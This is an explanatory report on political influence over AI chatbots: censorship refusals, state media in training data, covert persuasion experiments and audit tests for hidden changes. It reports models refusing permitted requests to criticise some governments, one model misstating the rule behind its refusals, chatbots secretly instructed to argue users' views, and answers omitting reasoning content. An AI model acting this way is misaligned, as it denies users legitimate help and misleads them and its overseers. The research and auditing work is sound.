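Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, to test whether Chinese models avoid these subjects simply because they learned from Chinese text, from which censors have been deleting material for decades. If that were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English, since it draws more heavily on text in the language of the question. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. A rule against discussing Liu Xiaobo, whether the developer applies it in post-training or in a classifier, can work in both languages.

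This doesn't rule out an effect of training data, because a model trained mostly on Chinese text may carry some of what it learned into English. Two other results suggest deliberate censorship. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version dated from before the 2023 measures took effect. However, ChatGLM began as academic research, which might explain its openness just as well.

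Pan and Xu caution that they observed the models at only one point in time and cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. They also tested the models through the API, so app users may have a different experience. The newest models in the study, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, and the refusal rates may not hold for their successors.

### How state media gets into American models

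A government can also affect a model it does not regulate. Companies train models on huge collections of web pages, and a state that controls its country's media has written or approved many of those pages. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) investigates this in six linked studies that provide different kinds of evidence.

| Study | Method | Kind of evidence |
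|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search an open training dataset for text from Chinese state media | Descriptive; shows that the text is there |
| 2 | Test whether commercial models can complete phrases from state media | Indirect; suggests that the models saw the text in training |
| 3 | Train a small open-weight model further on state media | Causal, for that model |
| 4 | Ask commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Causal for the effect of language, but not for the role of state media |
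| 5 | Repeat study 4 with real users' questions | The same as study 4 |
| 6 | Compare answers about 37 countries | Correlational |

The researchers started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for similar wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset with nearly 190 million Chinese documents. To do this, they counted every sequence of five words in each document and compared the counts:

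overlap = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of times that sequence i occurs in the two documents. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. If two documents each contain 500 different sequences, once each, they reach this threshold when they share 100 of them.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that excluded those sites would still collect most of the state's text.

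Since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, the team looked for signs that their models had learned the same material. It gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media and checked whether they produced something close to the rest. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

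The third study tested the effect of such text directly. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2, whose original training included very little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was not and called China a democratic country.

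The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in other languages, including English. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but it does not measure how far such news has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude. The articles came at the end of Llama 2's pre-training, and what a model learns last tends to influence it most. In a commercial model's training data, such articles are mixed with vast amounts of other text, and the developer then changes the model's behaviour further in post-training.

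The fourth study therefore tested commercial models for the same pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, which had been translated so that the assistants could not tell which language each answer came from. When the questions were about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When AI judges made the same comparison for more models, the share for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference also appeared with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

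*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy.

Patriotism could explain part of this difference. People may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do, and English-language writing about China may be unusually harsh. But several of the models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which patriotism does not explain well.

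In their cross-country study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, and asked four models 4,941 questions about them in both that language and English. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the national language differed little from those in English or were more critical. If patriotism were the main cause, answers in the national language should have been more favourable in those countries too.

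This result is only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ in wealth, for instance, or in how much people publish online, and these differences could affect the answers. The researchers found similar results with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, and with other measures of press freedom. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six studies together, though each result alone could have another cause.

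The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web* reports that the results held when the researchers repeated the phrase test, the language comparison and the cross-country study with the newest models available at publication. Anthropic and OpenAI did not respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment on the study, according to Tang.

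State media's influence on foreign models differs from direct control. In a separate comparison of answers in Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions.

### Requests to criticise leaders

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published a test of whether ten models refuse to criticise some governments more than others. One of them was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Meta set up the Board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and pays for it through a trust that Meta does not control. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) states that Meta had no role in the research. The results were not flattering to Meta.

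The Board chose five countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five places that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026, its researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each of four targets in every place: a named leader, that leader's office, an institution and the government. They made each request five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia.

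On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the freer group and 34% of those about the restrictive group. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the test shows that there is a difference but measures its size only roughly.

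Refusal rates were highest for China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, according to CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes*. Taiwan came fifth, ahead of Turkey, although Taiwan has strong protections for free speech and no law that would explain the refusals. Averaged over the ten models, its refusal rate was about 24%, against 11% for the other four freer places. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because China does, though the Board did not test this.

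The average also hides large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Freer places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

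Google made both the model that refused nothing and one that refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries, so a single company policy is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-5.2 refused fairly often, but at almost the same rate for both groups.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the king of Thailand. In one refusal to criticise Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but its other answers show that it did not follow such a rule in practice. The Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause, and that users may believe it anyway.

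The models refused to give an opinion 41% of the time for both restrictive and freer governments. But when they answered, they were less likely to find good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. They often cited the danger of protesting rather than approval of the government. The word "risk" appeared in the reasoning behind 57% of the answers that advised against protest in restrictive countries, compared with 12% in freer ones.

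The two DeepSeek models never answered that there were good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities. The Board used copies of these models on Google's cloud, with the cloud's optional filters switched off, so no Chinese company's classifier filtered the answers, which most likely came from the models' weights. This fits the national standard, under which companies should make the model itself comply.

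### What the Board could not separate

The Oversight Board names several possible causes for the refusals: patterns in the training data, side effects of post-training, and companies' decisions about legal risk or government pressure. It looked only at the models' answers, so it could not tell how much each cause contributed.

The wording of the flyer request makes another explanation plausible. It began by placing a protest in, say, Thailand, and nothing in it indicated that the user was in Australia. A model might reasonably have responded as if the user were in Thailand, where insulting the king can lead to years in prison. The Board warns that demonstrators in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it did not request a flyer for a protest in Brisbane. The limerick request mentioned no protest, and most models refused it less often than the flyer.

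Concern for the user's safety would explain many of the refusals, but not all of the inconsistencies. Claude could have written the flyer for a protester in Bangkok and included a warning about the law. It also refused four of five flyers against Taiwan's president, whose critics face no comparable danger. Even when a refusal is meant to protect the user, it extends the law's effect to people who are not subject to it.

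Meta declined to comment on the test, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond to Fortune's questions, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

### Law, caution, training data and planted text

A state's preferences can affect a chatbot's answers in at least four ways, which call for different responses. A legal order is the easiest to identify, because China publishes its rules and requires companies to register. It is also the clearest case of political capture, because the government decides which political answers are acceptable and can suspend a service that gives other answers. A Chinese company cannot lift these limits at home even if its customers dislike them.

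Companies can be cautious without a government order. Many AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, tell users to obey local law, and a model trained to respect such rules may apply Thailand's law to everyone who mentions Thailand. Officials can also press a company informally, as some have in the United States, and the public may never learn of it. Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by disclosing government requests and explaining which refusals they intended. They could also change these refusals themselves, since some models treated both groups of countries alike.

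Training data can slant a model even if nobody at the company decides to slant it. That kind of slant should vary with the language of the question, whereas a deliberate limit on a subject is more likely to apply in every language. Comparing answers across languages is therefore a useful but imperfect test, because a company may apply its limits less carefully in some languages, and a developer could hide the difference by translating every question into English first. Waight and colleagues point out that translation would remove the difference but not the underlying influence. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a business school researcher who was not involved in either study, told the Associated Press that developers should avoid treating thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent voices.

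Waight and colleagues found no evidence that any government had published text in order to influence the models that learn from it. China's scripted news was meant for human readers, and its effect on chatbots appears to be accidental. But the researchers expect governments to try, and authoritarian ones have some advantages. They can make many outlets repeat the same wording, which helps a model learn it, and they can afford to give their articles away. Independent newspapers increasingly charge readers, and some, including The New York Times, have sued to keep their work out of training data.

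Planted text and ordinary propaganda could lead a model to give the same answers, so it would be hard to tell them apart by studying the model. Investigators would need evidence of the government's intent, such as leaked instructions or a network of websites that publish official text but have almost no human readers.

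## Experiments on how far a slanted chatbot moves opinion

A slanted chatbot can change a policy or an election only if it changes what its users think. Most experiments pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and such chatbots are very persuasive. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to a provider secretly editing a system prompt and found a much smaller effect.

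### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, or on Claude Sonnet 5 if the user preferred. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants first spent about four weeks getting used to the service, and could import their preferences from another chatbot.

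In August 2026, the researchers divided 3,160 of these people at random into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot's system prompt contained a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once in a conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted, for instance when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the service without this instruction. Eight weeks later everyone took a survey, and one of those two groups (632 people) then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI.

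Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work.

One survey question was about paying every adult $1,500 a month. The hidden arguments moved support 1 percentage point towards the chatbot's side (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation moved it 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). The interval for the hidden arguments includes zero, so they may have had no effect on this question.

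Counting only supporters misses smaller changes, such as a move from strong to mild opposition. On the average of three questions with five-point scales, the hidden arguments moved people by 0.05 points and the open conversation by 0.49. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36. The effect of the hidden arguments only just passed the researchers' test for statistical significance. It was probably real, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.069 standard deviations, is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

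### Why the gap is so large

Many people in the hidden-argument group never saw the arguments. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of them. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggestions for conversations about money, which raised that share to 60% by the end. UBI came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who completed the survey, the hidden instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share who had at least one conversation containing an argument for the assigned side. If the instruction affected nobody else, its effect on those who saw an argument was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

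The hidden arguments were also short. Sentences that named UBI totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift more.

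Timing probably widened the gap too. The survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas a remark about UBI might have been weeks old. Among people who had a suitable opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Among those who had one in the seven days before, it was 0.059. This comparison is not randomised, because people chose their own conversations, but it is consistent with an effect that fades quickly. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later, which could have shown how much of the 21-point shift lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden arguments had so little effect.

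A pilot on the same service measured how the effect faded. In July, researchers paid participants to discuss social media's effect on mental health with the chatbot, which gave some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, so a hidden instruction can work reasonably well once people are discussing the relevant subject. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03 after nine weeks, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

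A provider could try to prompt more of these conversations by having its chatbot raise politics more often, but users might notice, as they did when Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated threads. Even the restrained instruction about UBI made people slightly more likely to say that the service seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less likely to say they would keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages, so the commercial penalty was mostly in their stated intentions.

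The experiment may understate how far a determined company could move opinion. The researchers changed only the system prompt, while a company could also train its model to be persuasive. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive information.

### What an open argument can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person, without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again.

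AI moved agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a non-political subject. Ordinary people moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after they had practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations. The AI's effect is close to that of the open conversation about UBI, where the shift of 0.49 points on a five-point scale equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

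The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. A few sentences about UBI in a conversation about something else may also have had so little effect because they contained so little information.

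AI could also change behaviour. After talking to it, people gave Save the Children 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than the comparison group did. With canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, the increase was 7 pence.

But Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

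*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. Support for a candidate seems harder to move than opinions about a policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

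These results apply to people who agree to have the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most of this research measures attitude change under enforced exposure. The median conversation in the British policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few users would choose to spend that long discussing a policy with a chatbot that disagrees with them.

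Providers could gain power even from open persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns all use the same few AI systems, the providers can influence the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Biased writing help and summaries

A chatbot can also influence people while it helps them with another task. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias.

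*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two more experiments, since run by researchers led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on subjects such as standardised tests or the death penalty while an AI system suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the suggestions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. A plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

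Warning people about the bias did not reduce the effect. By contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that distrust made ChatGPT less persuasive. Some of the experiment's 2,144 participants first read about political bias in ChatGPT, and some also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the party they opposed. A general warning may be less effective than a reason to think that the chatbot supports the opposing party.

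Even accurate summaries can shift opinions. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 strike and student protests in 1968. Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries gave slightly more liberal answers to related political questions than readers of Wikipedia's. Summaries with a deliberately liberal slant had about twice the effect. Summaries with a conservative slant moved opinions to the right, but mainly among readers who were already conservative. The effect of the ordinary summaries is the least certain of these results, because it was not statistically significant when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately.

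To make the main results comparable, the table gives each shift as a percentage of the full length of its scale. A one-point move on a five-point scale, for example, is 25%.

| What people encountered | Shift | When the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden remarks about UBI over eight weeks | 1% | At the end of the eight weeks |
| One open conversation about UBI | 12% | Immediately |
| One open conversation about a British policy | 13% | Immediately (2% after five to ten months) |
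| Slanted suggestions while writing an essay | Almost 12% | Soon after writing |
| Two history summaries with a deliberate liberal slant | 5% | Soon after reading |
| Two ordinary GPT-4o history summaries | 2.5% | Soon after reading |

The writing assistant shifted opinions almost as much as an open argument did, though its users hardly noticed the bias. But they were already writing about the subject the researchers had chosen, whereas the UBI chatbot depended on its users bringing up something related.

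### What the experiments leave out

These experiments mostly tested arguments or slanted wording that people could read. A chatbot can also leave out a fact or refuse to answer, as many did when asked to criticise certain governments, which gives the user no argument to notice or dispute. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might work. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they had to choose from those it offered.

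Researchers have measured what chatbots omit more directly than how those omissions affect users. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's final answers on sensitive subjects left out material that had appeared in its reasoning, which a count of refusals would miss. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of ten models that refusal rates alone do not fully measure political control.

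Eight weeks is long for an experiment, but people may use a chatbot for years. Weekly surveys during the UBI experiment showed no sign of the effect building up, though most participants had seen very few arguments. Company logs can cover much longer periods, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) cautions that researchers cannot easily use them to establish cause. If someone's politics and choice of chatbot both change over five years, either change might have led to the other.

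People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet. Fisher, Feng and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had participants discuss obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. The biased chatbots shifted participants' opinions and how they divided a public budget, sometimes against their own party's usual position. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested slanted summaries of health debates on 2,004 people. Summaries that emphasised benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue, but summaries that emphasised harms did not. Both experiments measured short-term effects, so they cannot show whether a first opinion formed from a chatbot's answer lasts.

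An experiment that compares individuals also can't show what would happen if people across a whole country used the same slanted chatbot. Users might repeat its claims to friends, and journalists might put them in articles, so the slant would reach people who never used the chatbot. Opponents and rival chatbots might also answer the claims. One chatbot may not give everyone the same slant, either. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models move their political answers towards the views a user has expressed, which could reinforce existing divisions instead of pushing everyone in one direction.

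### From one point to a million votes

A shift of 1 percentage point among 100 million voters is a million people. To turn the experimental result into votes, however, one has to make several assumptions:

changed votes = V × u × d × s × k,

where V is the number of voters, u the share who use the slanted chatbot, d the share of those users who do not already agree with its slant, s the shift among them, and k the share of the shift that lasts until the election. The answer is a million only if s is 1% and u, d and k are all 100%.

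The UBI experiment is the best evidence for s, but its confidence interval alone runs from 1.6 million votes moved against the chatbot's slant to 3.7 million moved toward it. Participants also had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid, which gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than it would have with many ordinary users. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election because people have firmer views. They cite Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

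The experiment also helps explain why d matters. Its chatbot argued against each person's view, so it supported UBI with some people and opposed it with others. A provider that wanted everyone to support UBI would waste many of its arguments on people who already did.

Suppose 30% of voters use the chatbot and half of them already agree with it. The million then falls to 150,000. In Hackenburg and colleagues' long follow-up, about 15% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which gives a rough idea of k. If the provider stopped slanting the chatbot that long before the election and the effect of the hidden slant faded at the same rate, about 22,500 changed votes would be left. A provider that continued until election day would avoid most of this loss.

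Even 150,000 votes would seldom decide a national election if they were spread across the country. But Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip one.

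## Detecting a hidden change from outside

Users may well miss a hidden slant. In the UBI experiment, people whose chatbot argued against their views trusted it about as much as everyone else did. To check for a suspected change, an outsider has to ask the system the same questions at different times and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, and some now repeat it every week.

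### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it would reply that as an AI it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of them, but 27% of its opinions changed. To see how much of this was chance, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% was a real change.

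*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, which is not the same as a loss of ability. Many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, because its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had collapsed and only 10% of its programs ran as delivered, down from 52%. But every number in the first version of the prime test was prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not, they found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime".

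The programs failed because the June version put extra text around the code. Once Chen and colleagues removed it, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. They also added 500 non-primes, many of them easy, to the prime-number test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. But a system that calls nearly every number non-prime, as the June version did, gets about half of these numbers right without doing any mathematics.

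The distinction also applies to political answers. A chatbot that stops giving opinions on immigration may still be able to give them, and might do so if the question is worded differently.

OpenAI had kept both snapshots available under different names, which made this comparison fairly easy. An auditor looking for a hidden change has only the current system and whatever answers somebody saved earlier.

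### Comparing two batches of answers

Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test to this situation. Other researchers had designed it to find out whether a company was using somebody else's system prompt without permission. It requires only the system's answers and works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a few questions on a subject, puts each one to the system several times and saves the answers.
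2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
3. An embedding model, a separate program, turns each answer into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction.
5. For each question, the auditor mixes the old and new answers, deals them at random into two new batches and measures the similarity again. A computer repeats this many times.
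6. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the two batches were at least as different as the real ones. If it is below a chosen threshold, here 5%, the auditor concludes that the system has changed.

The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity, which Waight and colleagues used to compare Chinese documents. It equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

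The shuffling shows how large a difference chance alone produces. If the system has not changed, the order of the answers doesn't matter, so the real batches should look like any random split. Suppose the real batches have a similarity of 0.96. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.96 or less, the p-value is 0.003 and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 300 do, the p-value is 0.3 and the auditor has no good evidence of a change, though the system may still have changed.

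Kröger and Barkett simulated all the changes. They collected one batch of answers with a neutral system prompt and another with a slanted one, and in control cases they left the prompt unchanged. In the first experiment, the slanted prompt gave the model one of 20 outlooks on religion, and the five questions covered subjects such as the influence of religion on national laws. In the second, the slanted prompt made the model sympathetic to a political controversy or conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, but told it not to say so, and the questions were about ordinary politics. The third used the system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4 and a version the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

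| Experiment | Model | Changes found | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
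| Real system prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The Grok experiment is the most realistic, because the real prompt is long and mostly concerns other matters, such as tools and subscriptions. But all 37 changes used the same rewritten prompt, so the test detected the same edit 37 times. The absence of false alarms in the 13 controls is also weak evidence, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce none in 13 controls about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). The researchers could not try the edit behind Grok's "white genocide" answers, because xAI never published it.

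The test can be too sensitive. Its original designers found that even typing errors in a system prompt could trigger it, so somebody has to read the answers to judge whether a change matters politically. It might also miss a narrow edit. The February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, for example, may have had little effect on Grok's answers about prayer in schools.

### Testing 20 topics every week

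At a 5% threshold, an auditor gets a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed. Testing 20 topics every week for a year takes 20 × 52 = 1,040 comparisons, so the auditor should expect about 52 false alarms even if the provider never changes the system. The chance of at least one false alarm in any given week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A newspaper that reported every alarm would wrongly accuse the provider about once a week. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this problem, but their experiments compared only two batches at a time.

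The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 1,040, or about 0.00005, which limits the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5%.

With the corrected threshold, the auditor misses more real changes. Suppose an edit reduces the share of answers that favour a higher minimum wage from 70% to 50%. With 90 answers in each batch, a standard comparison of two percentages would detect this about 80% of the time at the 5% threshold, but only about 10% of the time at the corrected one. The auditor would need about 280 answers per batch to get back to 80%.

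A cheaper option is to keep the 5% threshold and retest after each alarm, comparing new answers with a second saved batch. Reusing the first batch could repeat the error if that batch was unusual. About 5% of the 52 false alarms a year would survive the retest, which leaves two or three. Both tests would detect the minimum-wage edit about 64% of the time. However, a brief change, such as Grok's praise of Hitler, which lasted 16 hours, may end before the retest.

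*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes another option, a test whose false-alarm rate doesn't rise however often the auditor checks the results. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that small changes don't count. An auditor who checks 20 topics every week would still have to correct for the number of topics, but not for the number of weeks.

A fixed baseline also makes gradual changes easier to detect. If the share of a model's answers that support a higher minimum wage falls by one percentage point a week, an auditor who compares each week with the last will probably never notice. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline would show a fall of 20 points after 20 weeks.

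When a test finds no change, the auditor should report how large a change the test could have missed, as Kaplan (2026) recommends in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan checked a test by comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference, and then by creating changes of known strength. These changes came from training two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of the models could reason before answering. Its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off, but looked unaffected until the share reached 90% when reasoning was on. An auditor who tests only one setting could therefore miss a large change.

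### Monitoring projects

The cheapest monitoring method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to possible tokens instead of the text it produces. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of additional training. Checking one model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

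The team checked 189 API services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that companies ran for customers. It found one at xAI and none at OpenAI.

Many services, including GPT-6 Astra, do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the answers. It searches for questions on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so that even a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears. This works best at a low temperature, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support either. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), the auditor may also have to find new questions after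 a change. That paper instead uses one fixed set of questions for all models.

These methods can show that a model has changed but reveal little about its politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduced AI Watchman, a project that tracks refusals on 421 social and political topics. It has models repeat text from Wikipedia, which is fairly neutral, so a refusal probably reflects the subject rather than the wording. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion medication while Texas legislators were passing a bill on the subject. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5's refusals were back to normal a week later.

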